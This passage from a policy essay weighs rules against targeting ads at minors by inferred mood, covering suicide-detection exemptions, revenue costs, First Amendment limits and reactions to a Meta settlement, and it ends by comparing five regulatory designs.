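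Limiting a suicide-risk score to safety use would keep it out of the ad auction, but an ad delivery system doesn't need the score. It can learn from the same posts, deletions and late-night scrolling that the safety team uses. Preventing this means restricting which behaviour the ad system may use, which would not limit the safety team. Suicide detection is therefore a strong argument against banning all inference of feelings, but not against banning ads based on a minor's behaviour.

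The two purposes overlap when a company wants to withhold ads from someone in distress, as OpenAI says it does in some conversations about mental health. A sensible rule could let a company use signs of distress to withhold all ads, but not to choose which ads to show. An auditor could check this fairly easily, because a flagged session should contain no ads.

Reducing distressing posts is a less clear case. A feed could use signs of low mood to show a girl fewer videos about break-ups, but the same signs predict that she will watch them to the end. Calo's question about divergent interests applies here because a company gains little by ignoring a suicidal post but may lose viewing time by ranking the break-up videos lower.

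### What a restriction would cost

Ads pay for services that teenagers use for free, and a company that can't earn money from teenagers might stop serving them. According to EPIC, companies have responded similarly to Florida's age restrictions, deleting or suspending underage accounts instead of removing the addictive features that bring a service under the law.

A ban on all ads to minors would threaten Snapchat's business far more than Meta's. Minors accounted for an estimated 41% of Snapchat's American ad revenue, while Instagram's estimated $4 billion from American teenagers in 2022 equals about 2% of Meta's advertising revenue in 2025. A ban on profiling would cost platforms less, since they could still sell ads by age, region or subject. TikTok stopped showing personalised ads to teenagers in Europe in 2023 and still operates there.

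A law meant to limit profiling could give companies a reason to profile everyone, including adults, because a platform has to work out which users are minors to treat them differently. Greene objects that the Meta settlement puts every user through age estimation. Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, told Jackson that this would mean much more data collection and surveillance.

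Large platforms already estimate users' ages, which partly answers the objection about age checks. Kopp notes that OpenAI predicts users' ages from their behaviour, and that Meta applies its teen protections to people it believes to be teenagers even when their accounts list an adult birth date. The European rule also does not require platforms to collect extra data. But it is still a good objection to laws that demand near-certainty about age. A rule that protected users of every age would need no age checks, but platforms would lose more revenue and oppose it more strongly.

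### Free speech

American restrictions also have to comply with the First Amendment, which protects companies as well as people. In *It's Time to Educate the Public About the First Amendment Rights*, published by the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, Calvert (2026) argues that the public misunderstands the rights of social media platforms and that states should teach people about them.

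The free-speech objection is strongest against a ban on all ads to minors, because courts protect commercial messages too. Kopp favours such a ban but admits it is the part of her proposal most open to challenge. In 2001, the Supreme Court rejected one state's restrictions on tobacco ads near schools because they also kept truthful messages from adults.

A rule about data is less open to legal challenge, but it could still be struck down. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Court struck down a Vermont law that stopped drug companies from using records of doctors' prescriptions for marketing without consent, while researchers and others could still use them. A law that let platforms infer teenagers' moods for any purpose except advertising would be rather similar. The Court suggested that Vermont could have made a better case for a law allowing disclosure in only a few justified circumstances.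 This suggests that a law listing permitted uses, as California's chatbot law does, would be easier to defend than one that singles out marketing. Courts may also accept stricter limits when the law protects children. The law professor David Vladeck found most of Calo's argument persuasive but feared that some of the speech restraints Calo considered would fail in court.

In defense of regulation, Weiland (2026) argues in *No, the Meta Settlement Isn't a First Amendment Problem* that companies have used free speech to fight consumer protection laws, and that this dilutes its main purpose of supporting individual autonomy and self-government. Susser and colleagues think manipulation also damages autonomy.

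The other reply is about how the law is drafted. EPIC explains that a law which burdens speech regardless of its content must serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech, and must not burden substantially more speech than necessary. Every trial court to rule on the merits of an account ban has blocked it, though two appeals courts have let such laws operate while the cases continue. Design rules have done better in California, but an appeals court found the whole risk-assessment requirement in the state's design code probably unconstitutional because of one mention of "harmful content". A legislature would therefore be wiser to ban ads targeted using a minor's behaviour than to ban ads that make girls feel bad about their skin, even if the second ban is closer to what worries people.

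### Reactions to the Meta settlement

Because Meta agreed to the August 2026 settlement, no court had to decide whether a state could impose its terms. Critics accused the attorneys general of using pressure to get what they could not have achieved through legislation. Ruane thinks the constitutional questions about the settlement itself are largely closed, since both sides consented, but she doubts that users whose speech it restricts have any legal recourse. This is a real weakness because, unlike Meta, a 15-year-old who loses access to a post about sexuality never agreed to give up any rights.

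According to Calvert's *Unpacking Meta’s Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* (2026), about $5.3 billion of Meta's payment depends on YouTube and TikTok following suit, and each of those companies would have to pay about the same amount.

Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, said the settlement would end dangerous practices, according to the Free Speech Center's *Meta reaches landmark $18 billion settlement with states* (2026). Grosshans listed time limits, age checks and some independent oversight among the gains. But Mariana Olaizola Rosenblat of New York University called the optional feed a missed opportunity, because few users change their default settings. She would have let people choose the subjects and accounts that shape their recommendations.

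Unlike these complaints, the Center for Digital Democracy's *Meta Settlement Reaches the Features, Not the Engine* (2026) was about advertising. It estimated the annual payment at roughly ten days of Meta's profit, and argued that Meta could remove like counts and still want to hold attention and sell ads, which is why it built them. It also objected that much of the protection relies on Meta's own systems to identify children, when Meta has a commercial interest in the result.

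### Five designs compared

A legislature could restrict the ads themselves by banning the inference of minors' feelings, the commercial use of that inference, the profiling of minors for ads, or all ads to minors, or by regulating what an advertising system does. The table shows what each option would stop.

| Practice | Ban the inference | Ban its commercial use | Ban profiling for ads | Ban all ads | Regulate the system |
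|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selling access to teenagers labelled "insecure" | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A deleted selfie raising a forecast that nobody calls a mood | Doubtful | Doubtful | Yes | Yes | If tests reveal it |
| Higher bids on Sunday evenings | If the platform's mood research prompted them | If the platform's mood research prompted them | No | Yes | Possibly |
| An ad placed by the tone of a sad video in a personalised feed | No | No | Unclear | Yes | Possibly |
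| Any of these aimed at a 14-year-old registered as 20 | No | No | No | No | Partly |
| Suicide detection | Yes, without an exemption | No | No | No | No |

A ban on inferring mood would be hard to enforce. Inspectors could find a database field called "sadness" or a sales presentation about anxious students, but they could not detect mood encoded in several hundred unlabelled numbers. Companies would lose little revenue under a ban, but it could greatly reduce safety.

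**Banning commercial use** keeps the safety tools. It would add to American law, since Kopp reports that no US law prohibits companies from inferring a minor's emotional state to shape what they sell to that minor. An auditor could check whether labelled scores ever reach the ad system. But the platform could still say, perhaps truthfully, that its forecasts contain no emotions, and the dispute would then be about what the forecast numbers mean. At the guessed 1% of revenue, this would be the cheapest design, but it also most resembles Vermont's law.

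**Banning profiling for ads** avoids the dispute by cutting off the behaviour records, whatever software could infer from them. Outsiders can partly check compliance with paired test accounts, without seeing the company's models. The ban wouldn't change the feed that showed the girl half an hour of videos about skin, or stop a brand from bidding more on Sundays. The cost depends on how much less platforms would earn from ads chosen by age, region and subject. If they earned 30% less, the six platforms in the 2022 estimate would lose about $3.3 billion of the $11 billion a year they make from American minors.

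**Banning all ads** is the easiest rule to check, because a tester with a teenager's account only has to look for an ad. It also removes much of a platform's reason to keep minors scrolling, though a company may still want them as future adult customers. Sellers would move to whatever the law didn't count as an ad, such as paid influencers or brand-run chatbots. Kopp would count much of this as advertising, including attempts to make AI assistants recommend a brand. A broader definition would make the ban cover more truthful speech. Platforms would also lose the entire $11 billion.

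Kopp's main proposal is to regulate the system, and the Center for Digital Democracy repeated it after the settlement. She argues that laws about stored data do not cover software that keeps no record of its guesses and relies on patterns learned from millions of other people. She would therefore ban certain functions when companies direct them at minors, such as inferring emotions for commercial purposes or optimising for how persuadable someone is. Companies would also have to disclose what their systems maximise, assess harms before and after launch, and accept independent audits of commercial influence on their AI models.

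Children would be protected even if a company did not know they were children. If a system's outputs reached minors disproportionately, the company would have to show that it had taken adequate steps against the prohibited practices. Suppose teenagers are 6% of an app's users but receive 18% of a diet ad's showings. The company would have to explain the difference, which would not itself be a violation because teenagers might simply like the product. The company could estimate such shares by checking the ages of a random sample of users, which involves much less data than checking everyone.

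Counting the teenagers who see an ad would not show whether it was targeted by mood, though. A diet ad's audience could be exactly 6% teenagers, and the ad could still go mostly to unhappy teenagers within that group. Detecting this would take an audit like the one described earlier, in which volunteers report their moods, and a law would have to make the company cooperate.

Kopp's list is also broader than it first appears. She would prohibit optimising for "measured behavioral change" in minors, and a purchase is a measured change in behaviour. Read literally, this would stop platforms from showing ads to the teenagers most likely to buy, which is ordinary practice, so the proposal could cost them as much as a ban on profiling, plus the cost of audits. A narrower version could allow purchase forecasts and prohibit only systems that, in tests with volunteers, show teenagers more of certain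 ads on the evenings when they feel worst. Legislators would have to decide which ads to cover and how large a difference to prohibit, and platforms would have to let someone measure it.
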